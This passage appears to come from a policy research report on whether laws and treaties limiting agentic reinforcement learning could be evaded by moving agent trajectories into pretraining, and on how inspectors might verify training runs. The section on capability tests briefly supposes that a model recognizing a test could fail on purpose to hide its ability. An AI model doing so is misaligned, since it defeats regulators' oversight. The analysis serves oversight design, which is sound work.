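|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFT of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3 billion | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
| AliceAI's reasoning and agentic stage | 3 billion | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
| AgentFounder's continual pretraining | 3 billion | 300 billion | 5.4 × 10²¹ | No report needed |
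| Mid-training of Nemotron 3.5 Super | 12 billion | 280 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| daVinci-Dev's recordings and Python pull requests | 72 billion | 46.4 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| GLM-5's mid-training | 40 billion | 1.55 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Over the cap |

Only GLM-5's developers would gain from relabelling, and much of their stage was not agentic. The others could call their training post-training and still comply. Three of the six would not need permission, and the whitelist would not apply to them. By MIRI's estimate of chip speed, 16 H100s could run AgentFounder's entire agentic stage in about four days, though long sequences would increase that time.

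Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty to stop models from becoming much more capable than today's, not to restrict agents, so none of this is a failure by its own standard. They consider models trained at around 10²² FLOP harmless so far. MIRI also acknowledges that researchers understand the effect of compute on capability much less well in post-training than in pretraining. But these caps would be at least ten times too high for a rule on agentic training. AliceAI's last stage, which was followed by a 23-point rise on SWE-bench Verified, used about one-twentieth of the post-training allowance. A cap low enough to restrict agentic training would also cover much ordinary fine-tuning, unless the rule could separate agentic data from the rest.

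### The EU's "large pre-training run"

The EU's AI Act is law, and its rules for general-purpose models refer to a training phase. Companies that put such models on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, must also assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. How far these duties extend depends on when the lifecycle starts and whether later training creates a new model with its own duties.

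The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as starting at the beginning of the "large pre-training run". A footnote describes this as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Everything the same provider does to the model afterwards, including any fine-tuning or other post-training, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

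For most purposes, the provider gains nothing by moving agentic data between pretraining and fine-tuning, because its duties cover both phases and the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold applies to cumulative compute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 17.5 trillion tokens, it reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies. Another 500 billion tokens of agentic trajectories add 3 × 10²³ FLOP in either phase.

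The guidelines also settle some accounting questions that MIRI leaves open. For the systemic-risk threshold, providers must count the compute they used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they threw away. In the date-bug example, the developer generates 1,000 attempts and keeps 200. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the models doing the generating and the training are the same size, generating the 1,000 attempts takes 2,000 units of compute and training on the 200 successes takes 1,200. Counting only the training would miss more than 60% of the compute.

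Two exceptions matter for agents. Providers do not have to count generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, or training a parent model whose outputs they use in distillation. A developer who trains on public trajectories from someone else's agent therefore counts only its own training on them, although most of the effort went into that agent.

The phase does matter for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), points out that a provider can arguably modify such a model and keep the extra time, because the modified version is still the same model. A new large pretraining run, however, would create a new model without the extra time.

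This gives the developer the opposite incentive from the one in MIRI's draft treaty, under which it would want the agentic stage to count as pretraining. With an old model in the EU, it would want even a very long stage to count as further development. The footnote doesn't specify how large a run must be or whether it must start from fresh parameters. Teuken's second run of 3 trillion tokens is a doubtful case because it was as large as the first and also built general capabilities, but it continued from the existing model.

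The European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that it is currently "hard to define a good boundary" between modifications that matter and those that don't. For now, to provide legal certainty, it treats all of one provider's versions that descend from the same large pretraining run as one model. It concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release counts as a new model, and that the transitional period may still cover some current releases.

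Earlier working documents were stricter with original providers and would have applied a compute test to their changes as well, according to Clifford Chance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final version with the draft and notes that only other companies now face that test.

### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another provider's model also becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change. The company normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

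Suppose a company adds 500 billion tokens of agent trajectories to somebody else's model, which trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. The number of active parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out:

500 billion ÷ 17.5 trillion ≈ 2.9%

The company would have to add more than 5.8 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. If it had also generated all the trajectories privately, with a model of the same size and a success rate of one in five, counting the generation would raise its share to about 8%.

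AliceAI improved greatly at software repair during a reasoning and agentic stage that used 1.6% as many tokens as its general pretraining. If another company had taken the earlier checkpoint and run that stage itself, it would normally have had no provider's duties under the one-third rule.

If the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The second limit, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is fairly low. Training on 500 billion tokens would exceed it for a model with 100 billion active parameters, but not for one with 3 billion.

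The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It assumes that a modification large enough to meet the criterion will change a model significantly, but the evidence on agentic data suggests that much smaller ones can too. Since compute is only an indication, the Commission could in principle decide that a 3% modification had changed a model's capabilities enough to count. The guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice, but a company planning such a modification would reasonably rely on the compute threshold.

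The one-third rule depends on who does the training, not on what the phase is called. Continual pretraining, SFT and RL all count as modification when a downstream company does them. A company could not escape the rule by calling its work mid-training, though it would rarely need to escape it.

The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines as the technology develops. In May 2026 its publication page still offered only the July 2025 version, which appears to be the latest.

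### SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that also set separate thresholds for training and fine-tuning. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost above $10 million. Copies with less fine-tuning would have counted as derivatives of the original model.

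The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the parameters of an already trained covered model by exposing it to additional data. This definition relies only on the order of training, and it has the usual weakness that nobody can say exactly when a model is "trained". The threshold was so high that the ambiguity would seldom have mattered. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to 50 trillion tokens. The 500 billion tokens in the running example would have used 1% of that.

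Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. A model with few active parameters that is trained for agentic tasks fits that description well.

### Whether any law restricts agentic reinforcement learning

No provision of the AI Act restricts agentic RL as such. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and apps that generate non-consensual sexual images. All nine are uses or functions of AI systems rather than training methods. Recital 97 mentions reinforcement learning only as one of several ways to train general-purpose models.

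The Act has no separate category for agents either, and they fall under the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. This designation adds duties but does not ban the training.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their obligations.

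Outside the EU, no law in force appears to restrict agentic RL as such. California's SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed bill, requires transparency from developers of the largest models but lets them choose their training methods. A developer that moves trajectories into mid-training today is therefore not evading a legal limit on agentic RL.

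## What an inspector could establish from a training run

The evasion argument's last premise is that an inspector would not notice agentic data in an earlier phase, or would notice it and have no ground to object. To test this, suppose that a rule on agentic RL and fine-tuning is in force, and that inspectors can demand a developer's records and enter its data centres. They would have to answer three separate questions:

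- **Authenticity:** do the records describe the run that produced this model?
- **Content:** do they show agentic data?
- **Phase:** does that data fall in the phase the rule covers?

An inspector with a complete and genuine training log could find 100 billion tokens of agent trajectories in it and still not know whether the developer had broken the rule.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

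| Evidence | Authenticity | Content | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifest (a list of datasets and token counts) | None by itself, since the developer writes it | As good as the developer's labels | The developer's own names for its stages |
| Random samples of the data | Needs a separate check that the model trained on them | Strong, if the inspector can classify the samples | Position in the run, if the developer kept the order |
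| Loss masks | None | A weak hint | None |
| Chat templates | None | A hint that the text is a conversation or an agent run | None |
| Saved checkpoints | Strong, if the inspector can re-run the training between them | Indirect | The order of events |
| Records of rollouts and environments | Partial, since they must match the checkpoints | Strong | Strong for a rule on RL |
| Pattern of chip use | Independent evidence that training took place | None | Separates training from inference, but not one phase from another |

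An inspector could find all the agent traces in NVIDIA's mid-training data with a simple search for chat-template markers, because only those traces use a chat template. In another developer's corpus, the same markers could come from ordinary conversations, so finding them would not establish that the corpus contains agent traces.

Loss masks are less informative, because Singhal and colleagues mask tool replies but also mask file headers, commit hashes and timestamps in material that people wrote. In their examples of multi-file edits, which come from pull requests, only 51% of the tokens count towards the loss. Tool names help somewhat, since ten names account for about 78% of the calls in an early snapshot of the traces, but some of them, such as "read", "write" and "shell", are common in ordinary code.

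### Sampling the data

Most pretraining corpora are far too large to read, but an inspector can sample them. Yandex's two documented sources of agent runs contain about 8 billion tokens. Yandex put them in a separate last stage, but suppose it had spread them through its 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining. Their share would be

p = (8 × 10⁹) ÷ (17.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.046%

The inspector picks token positions at random and reads the document around each one. The chance that n samples include at least one trajectory is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

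n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 6,600

At three minutes per document, that is about 330 hours of reading, which a small team could do in two weeks. If the same trajectories were in a separate stage of 280 billion tokens, about 100 samples would be enough.

The inspector picks tokens rather than documents because trajectories are long. NVIDIA's traces average just under 40,000 tokens each. If ordinary documents averaged 1,000, trajectories would make up a much smaller share of documents than of tokens, and an inspector who picked documents at random would need about 40 times as many samples.

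If 6,600 samples contain no trajectory, the inspector can be 95% confident that the share of trajectories is below about 0.046%. Measuring a share that small accurately is harder, because the inspector should expect only about three trajectories in 6,600 samples.

This calculation assumes that the developer has handed over the real data and that the inspector can recognize a trajectory on sight. If the developer is honest, the main difficulty is recognizing trajectories. An inspector who wrongly labels 1% of ordinary documents as trajectories would report about 66 false ones in 6,600 samples, along with the three real ones.

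Better-trained reviewers would make fewer mistakes, but they would still need a definition of "agentic". In the early snapshot of NVIDIA's traces, 17% contain only one turn by the model, and it is debatable whether a single turn counts as multi-step action. The definition can also change the result more than sampling error does. With 6,600 samples of NVIDIA's mixture, an inspector could measure the share of traces to within about 0.7 percentage points. The agentic share is 10% if only traces count, but rises to 55% if pull requests, code changes and build logs are included.

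If the definition requires that a model chose the actions, the inspector also needs to know where each document came from. A useful manifest would therefore record each dataset's token count, the model that produced it, and the environment in which it was produced.

### Checking that the records are genuine

Research on verification has mostly dealt with authenticity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system with three parts. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip saves a hash of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and this short fingerprint changes if any of the weights change. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Governments keep a register of who owns which chips, so that inspectors can pick chips at random.

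When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the transcript that accounts for it. The inspectors then re-run short segments of the training to check whether each checkpoint leads to the next. To protect trade secrets, they do this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and they see only the results.

Shavit says such a system could establish facts including the properties of the training data and the fraction of steps that used RL. One of the example rules limits the performance of a model that has had more than a set amount of RL for code generation. An inspector with an authentic transcript could enforce that rule whatever the developer called the stage.

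The proposal depends on secure chips, a complete register and a reliable way to detect forged transcripts, which Shavit describes as an open problem. It also works best for very large runs. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

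Agentic stages are much smaller, so random chip inspections are a poor way to find an undeclared one. For a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, Shavit's method takes about 24,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's. By the same formula, a separate run the size of AliceAI's last stage would take about 1.5 million a year, or an average of 15 per chip. Random inspections could still help authenticate a declared agentic stage.

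Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a cheaper check on transcripts. It relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the transcript is genuine, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. It did so in experiments with GPT-2, at 124 million parameters, and with Pythia models of up to 1 billion. The test needs about 1% of the data, and the new checks together require about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

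The developer must also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single document would change the entire order, which makes it very hard to build a false dataset that fits the same checkpoints.

The memorization test can confirm that declared trajectories were part of the run, but it cannot reveal undeclared ones, because an inspector cannot test text they have never seen. To find undeclared data, Choi and colleagues look for unusually large changes between checkpoints and re-run the suspicious segments. This worked when they added 5% GitHub code to one segment of web text, but they say the method does not reliably catch small additions. A share of 0.046% is far smaller, so the sampling calculation is only as reliable as the developer's disclosure. Memorization also appeared weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low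 and many developers add their agentic data.

Researchers also have not proved that any of these checks are secure. Choi and colleagues call theirs an opening proposal. They assume that the inspector is allowed to see the data and the weights, and can reproduce parts of the training on suitable hardware.

Later work tries to combine such tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys approaches for three example policy goals. It concludes that many of the ideal techniques are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often compensate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, organizes the options into six layers because earlier proposals had left it unclear how different mechanisms could cover one another's weaknesses. The draft treaty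 by Scher and colleagues would also rely on inspectors at first, giving them ongoing physical access to chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant monitoring.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves more evidence

In ordinary RL, the model must generate text during training. NVIDIA's short RL run used 256 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each, which makes 4,096 attempts per step and 81,920 over 20 steps. At the mid-trained model's average of about 4,600 tokens per attempt, the run produced about 377 million tokens of new text. Fourteen kinds of environment supplied the tasks and scores. A run like this normally leaves prompts, attempts, scores and environment logs, which an inspector can compare with the checkpoints.

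Training on stored trajectories involves none of this, because the software reads finished text from a disk, as it would read an encyclopedia. Perplexity, an AI search company, contributed some of the traces in NVIDIA's mixture, so NVIDIA may have no record of how an agent produced them.

To prove agentic RL, an inspector would need to show that the model acted in an environment and that scores on the text it generated were used to update it. Generated text alone is not enough, because developers also generate text to test checkpoints, and the pretraining method RLP has the model generate thoughts about ordinary documents.

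An inspector can test more cleanly for on-policy RL by checking when the data was fixed. A developer that trains on stored text can give the inspector a hash of the whole dataset before the first step, but a developer using on-policy RL cannot, because the attempts in step 2 depend on the weights after step 1. Shavit and Choi et al. both treat this as a limitation, since their methods of committing to the data in advance do not extend to RL. The limitation is useful for a rule on RL, because if a developer commits to all of its data in advance and the checkpoints are consistent with training on that data, the inspector has good evidence that the run contained no on-policy RL.

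That evidence would also clear a run trained on successful attempts from someone else's RL, however capable an agent it produced.

### What chip use can add

An inspector could take measurements from chips without relying on the developer's records. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second traces. Their classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The step that updates the parameters was especially easy to recognize.

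In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine chip models. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest of the disguised workloads.

A power meter for a whole facility would be easier to protect from tampering. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of large training runs, in which chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results. In simulations where nobody tried to disguise the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They have not tested it on a real facility. They caution that the method detects the rhythm,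 so other work with a similar cycle can set it off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or financial modelling.

These methods could expose a training run that the developer left off its list, but they cannot identify the run's phase. Rahman and Tajdari count fine-tuning as training, and their list of training workloads has no category for RL. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, fine-tuning has a rhythm of 0.3 to 0.7 cycles per second and other training has one of 0.5 to 1.5. These ranges overlap, and both are assumptions of the model. RL might be recognizable because it combines generation with weight updates. But next-token training on trajectories does the same kind of computation as next-token training on web pages, so power readings are little help in telling them apart.

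### Facts that leave the phase open

Suppose an inspector has authentic transcripts from two developers, A and B, who trained on the same trajectories. A used them in a separate last stage, while B used them throughout the run. The inspector knows where every trajectory appears in each run, and nobody disputes the facts.

Whether either developer broke the rule still depends on when pretraining ends under the rule's wording, and more evidence would not help the inspector choose between the possible readings.

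An inspector would probably notice the move if it involved a large amount of disclosed agentic data, because a modest sample would find it. Small or undisclosed amounts would be easier to miss. Even with perfect evidence, the inspector might have no ground to object unless the rule provides another one, such as a list of permitted techniques that applies in every phase.

### Testing the base model instead

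A regulator could try to avoid all this by testing the base model for agentic ability with *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025). Most base models cannot operate tools reliably enough to take an agent benchmark, so *APTBench* turns successful trajectories into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. For the date bug, the model could receive the complaint and the steps so far, then choose the next step or write the next command. The benchmark has 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on research. Most prompts include three worked examples so that a base model can pick up the format.

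Scores vary widely between models of similar size. On the software questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% and SmolLM3-3B 24.3%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the main reason is whether a model's pretraining data was designed with agents in mind. An inspector who drew the same inference from the scores could be wrong, because these models also differ in other ways. GLM-4.5's mid-training included agent trajectories, yet its base model scored 0% on writing the next command in a software repair. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%, so the zero may well be a formatting failure. An inspector who relied on that part of the test would have missed the trajectories.

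Yu and colleagues also checked 1,682 of the software questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the marked answer was wrong or another was equally good. One question had two identical options, only one of which was marked correct. Ranking ten base models by their average software score still gave nearly the same order as ranking their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The score may be good enough for choosing a model to develop, but it would be hard to defend as evidence of a violation.

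Singhal and colleagues tried four other measures on NVIDIA's base models. All four improved with mid-training, but their scores did not track results after SFT closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe. One of them, LoCoDiff, gives the model the history of changes to a file and asks for the final version. Lightning reproduced none of the files exactly before mid-training, 21.5% after 100 billion tokens and 26.8% after 500 billion. Most of that gain came from commit histories, which contain no agent trajectories. In a separate comparison, 10 billion tokens of mid-training produced a score of 29.8% when half the data was code changes and 1.3% when none was. A regulator therefore could not treat a high score as evidence that a model was trained on agent trajectories.

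Yu and colleagues, also mostly at NVIDIA, predicted post-trained results much better by measuring how much probability a base model gives to the step that solves a task in a successful trajectory. The rank correlation was 0.96. Singhal and colleagues included a version of this measure among their four, and their findings probably differ because they compared more similar models. Yu and colleagues ranked ten models whose post-trained scores ran from 38.8% to 80.6%, while Singhal and colleagues compared versions of the same model that differed by a few points. An inspector trying to detect the effect of one stage would face that second, harder problem.

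An inspector can also test a base model by running it directly as an agent. Yu and colleagues ran six base models this way on SWE-bench Verified. Five solved nothing, but Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2%, although it ranked only fourth of the six after post-training. They think it was probably familiar with the format of agent interactions. If a base model can operate tools without further training, an inspector has a reason to look at its data. A score of zero is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned from trajectories in a format that the test does not use.

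Singhal and colleagues put more trust in their fixed SFT test, which could serve as a legal trigger. The test measures what the model can do after a known amount of further training, but it cannot show in which phase the model acquired the ability. It could replace inspection only under a rule that does not depend on the phase.

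## Definitions that do not depend on the phase

A rule could avoid the question of phases by depending on something that stays the same when a developer moves data. The candidates are total compute, the content of the data, the data's origin, the trained model's ability, the way people run the system, and the developer's purpose. Three runs described earlier can serve as test cases:

- Instruction Pre-Training, in which Cheng and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text and generated question–answer pairs.
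- AliceAI, which learned from reasoning and agentic data in the last of its four pretraining stages.
- A conventional RL run, the 20 steps that Singhal and colleagues gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with 81,920 scored attempts at tasks.

Someone worried about autonomous agents would want a rule to cover AliceAI and the RL run and to leave Instruction Pre-Training alone.

### Total compute

The simplest wording ignores what the compute was for:

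> These duties apply to any model that a developer trains with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting every stage of training.

California's SB 53 comes close to a definition that doesn't depend on the phase. The text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". It doesn't mention mid-training, but the compute used in that stage should count whether the stage belongs to the original run or to the modifications. The law can also apply before the total reaches 10²⁶ operations, because it covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" that much compute.

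New York has adopted the same test. Its RAISE Act originally also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendments removed both provisions, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, S. 8828 in the New York State Senate (2026), repeats California's counting clause. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

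Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The bill, formally titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same clause and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its transparency duties and followed its own safety framework. This task does not require the auditor to look for agent trajectories in the training data.

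The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would count compute used for fine-tuning, RL "or other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. A separate stage of next-token training on an undeployed model does not fit that definition, so its compute would count only as part of the original run or as fine-tuning. A developer could therefore again dispute which phase the training belongs to. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, which could settle the matter.

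The bill is part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved in committee had done so.

None of these texts would cover any of the three test cases. By the usual estimate, Cheng and colleagues' model took 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and all four stages of AliceAI took about 3.3 × 10²³. The RL run added about 9 × 10¹⁸, counting both generation and training. AliceAI and Lightning each have about 3 billion active parameters, and a model of that size would have to train on about 5,600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

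The laws cover any model above 10²⁶ FLOP, even one that has never trained on a trajectory. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that analysts expect about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It adds that a federal executive order on a voluntary regime for frontier models gives no compute figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

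A more basic objection is that a compute total counts every FLOP equally. The research group Epoch AI, in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that a FLOP of reasoning training now adds more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which probably started from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%, after additional training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the score very little.

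Some of o1's gain came from thinking longer before it answered, so the comparison overstates the effect of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more clearly. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of RL, which used about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining.

A regulator could give agentic training more weight in the total. But AliceAI's last stage used only 5.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, so each of those FLOP would have to count about 20,000 times to bring the model's total up to 10²⁶. Someone would also have to decide which FLOP were agentic, a decision that using a total was supposed to avoid. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold, which would cover fewer models, but could not lower it.

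The state laws also don't mention compute used to generate data, which the EU's guidelines count in most cases. Cheng and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter synthesizer over about 20 billion tokens of web text to write 10 billion tokens of pairs. That took at least 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than the 3 × 10²⁰ needed to train the smaller of their two models.

Epoch AI itself gives the best defence of compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before they start training, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and figures are comparable between companies. Regulators can therefore use total compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but not to determine which of them are agents.

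### Agent trajectories at any stage

A rule aimed at agents could name the data:

> Nobody may train a model on agent trajectories without a licence, whatever the training stage or loss function. An agent trajectory is a record of actions that a model chose, with or without their results.

This rule gives the desired answer in all three cases. The attempts in the RL run are trajectories, and the model trains on them. AliceAI's last stage contains trajectories from several sources. Cheng and colleagues' pairs record no actions, so their model is exempt. The rule also treats developers A and B alike, because it doesn't matter whether the trajectories come in a separate stage or throughout the run.

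The rule needs a minimum amount so that it exempts stray agent logs from the web. If the minimum were a share of the training data, it would have to be tiny. Yandex's search trajectories came to about 1 billion tokens, or 0.006% of AliceAI's training data, yet *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports that adding them raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through documents, by about 3 points. An absolute minimum would be easier to apply, but it would also have to be low, since 100 trajectories were enough to turn Kimi-Dev into a working agent.

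The main weakness of the draft wording is that developers can substitute training data it doesn't cover. *daVinci-Dev* criticizes Kimi-Dev's mid-training for teaching file retrieval and file editing separately instead of as parts of one continuous process. Under the draft wording, teaching them separately would be an advantage, because an exercise in finding the faulty file for the date bug records no actions by a model. The developer could use any number of such exercises. Yandex mixed trajectories with software exercises that involve no agent, and could likewise have kept only the exercises.

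But substitutes for trajectories have so far done more to prepare models to become agents than to replace the trajectories. Kimi-Dev still needed its 100 trajectories, and the daVinci-Dev models needed recordings of agents. Under a phase-based rule, a developer could add those recordings in a phase the rule doesn't cover, whereas a rule based on content would apply to them in any phase.

### Data generated or selected by results

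Another approach is to ask how the data came into existence:

> The limit applies to training on data that a model generated by acting in an environment, data that anyone selected or weighted by the outcome of a model's actions, and data made from either kind.

This wording covers RL and training on recorded successes together, because a single update on a model's own recorded successes can equal an RL step. The last sentence covers a developer that turns trajectories into reading exercises, as *TrajLong* (Peng et al.) does.

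The rule plainly covers the RL run and AliceAI's trajectories. The rest of AliceAI's last stage is harder to classify. If submitting a program counts as an action, the rule also covers the programming-contest solutions that passed Yandex's tests, although they contain no multi-step tool use. Yandex chose many of the mathematics solutions by agreement between attempts, which is arguably not an outcome.

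Selecting by agreement doesn't necessarily give a developer worse data, either. Yandex also tried rejecting solutions that disagreed with answers extracted from the source documents, and performance fell. Many of the extracted answers or problem statements were faulty. A rule limited to data selected by outcomes would leave developers a usable alternative, so the draft needs its separate clause on data generated by acting.

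Instruction Pre-Training is exempt because the synthesizer did not act in an environment and nobody selected its answers by their results. If Cheng and colleagues had used a program to remove wrong answers, their data would have come closer to being covered by the rule. A badly worded provenance test could discourage developers from checking the quality of their data.

The greatest difficulty is that text doesn't show where it came from. Public code now includes changes that AI agents wrote and programmers kept because the tests passed. Under the draft wording, a developer that trains on this code is using restricted data, probably without knowing which files contain it.

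New York's original distillation clause was a narrow provenance test, since it covered a model based on which model it had learned from. It is a precedent for such a test, but not an encouraging one, because it stayed in the law for just over three months.

A regulator could limit the rule to data whose origin the developer knows or should know, which would exempt stray files from the web. Developers that run their own agents have logs, and those that buy trajectories can require a record of how the seller made them. Some unlabelled restricted data would get through, but a developer could hardly claim not to recognize a set of 74,000 recorded agent runs like the one behind *daVinci-Dev*.

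### Ability after standard fine-tuning

A rule based on NVIDIA's fixed SFT test could read:

> Before release, the developer gives the regulator a copy of the model. The regulator fine-tunes it on a standard set of agent trajectories. The duties apply if the model then solves more than half of a standard set of tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, AliceAI's checkpoint from before the last stage solved 31.0% of the tasks and the released one solved 54.2%, both after the same fine-tuning. If the rule used this benchmark, it would exempt the earlier checkpoint and cover the later one, whatever Yandex called the stage between them. Lightning was already above 50% before its RL run, so the rule would cover it with or without RL. Nobody has reported testing Cheng and colleagues' model as an agent, but a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens would almost certainly fall far below the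 threshold.

In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that Congress should have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a legal definition of frontier AI based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks, and update it regularly. She reasons that distillation and similar methods produce capable models with little training compute, so two models with identical abilities can fall under different rules.

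Whether a model meets a legal threshold would depend heavily on small choices in the test. On VitaBench, AliceAI solved 23.6% of tasks at the first attempt and 52.0% when allowed four, so a 50% threshold would cover it only if the test allowed repeated attempts. The tasks can also be faulty. Yandex found broken environments in its internal test of 600 agent tasks, on which GLM-4.5 scored 69.8% and the later GLM-4.7 scored 67.3%. Yandex considers the test useful for comparing data mixtures but warns against relying on the absolute scores, which a legal threshold would use.

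A regulator could set a threshold for ability, but ability also grows without an obvious place to draw a line. In *Youtu-LLM*, the base model's score on agent-like questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agentic mid-training tokens. After post-training, the version with agentic mid-training scored 33.9% on GAIA, compared with 31.1% for the version without it.

The test's main flaw is its timing, because it measures a model that already exists. This matters most to people who accept Cohen, Kolt and colleagues' argument that nobody can safely test a dangerous agent. A defender of the test could reply that repairing software in a sandbox is harmless and gives the model no real chance to escape. A model that recognizes the test could also fail on purpose. Fine-tuning it on successful work should make this harder, but it is uncertain how well that would work on a model trying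 to hide its ability.

The regulator could instead test checkpoints during training and stop the run when one crosses the threshold. For small stages, these tests would take a lot of compute. Ten tests of AliceAI, each with 33 billion tokens of SFT (the shorter of NVIDIA's two versions), would take about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than the whole last stage. Tests could also come too late if ability rises quickly at the start. Youtu-LLM made a significant part of its gain in the first 34 billion of 340 billion tokens.

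### How long a system acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate what agents do and leave their training aside. A rule based on his proposal could read:

> Nobody may let an AI system take more than T actions in a row without human approval, either in use or in training.

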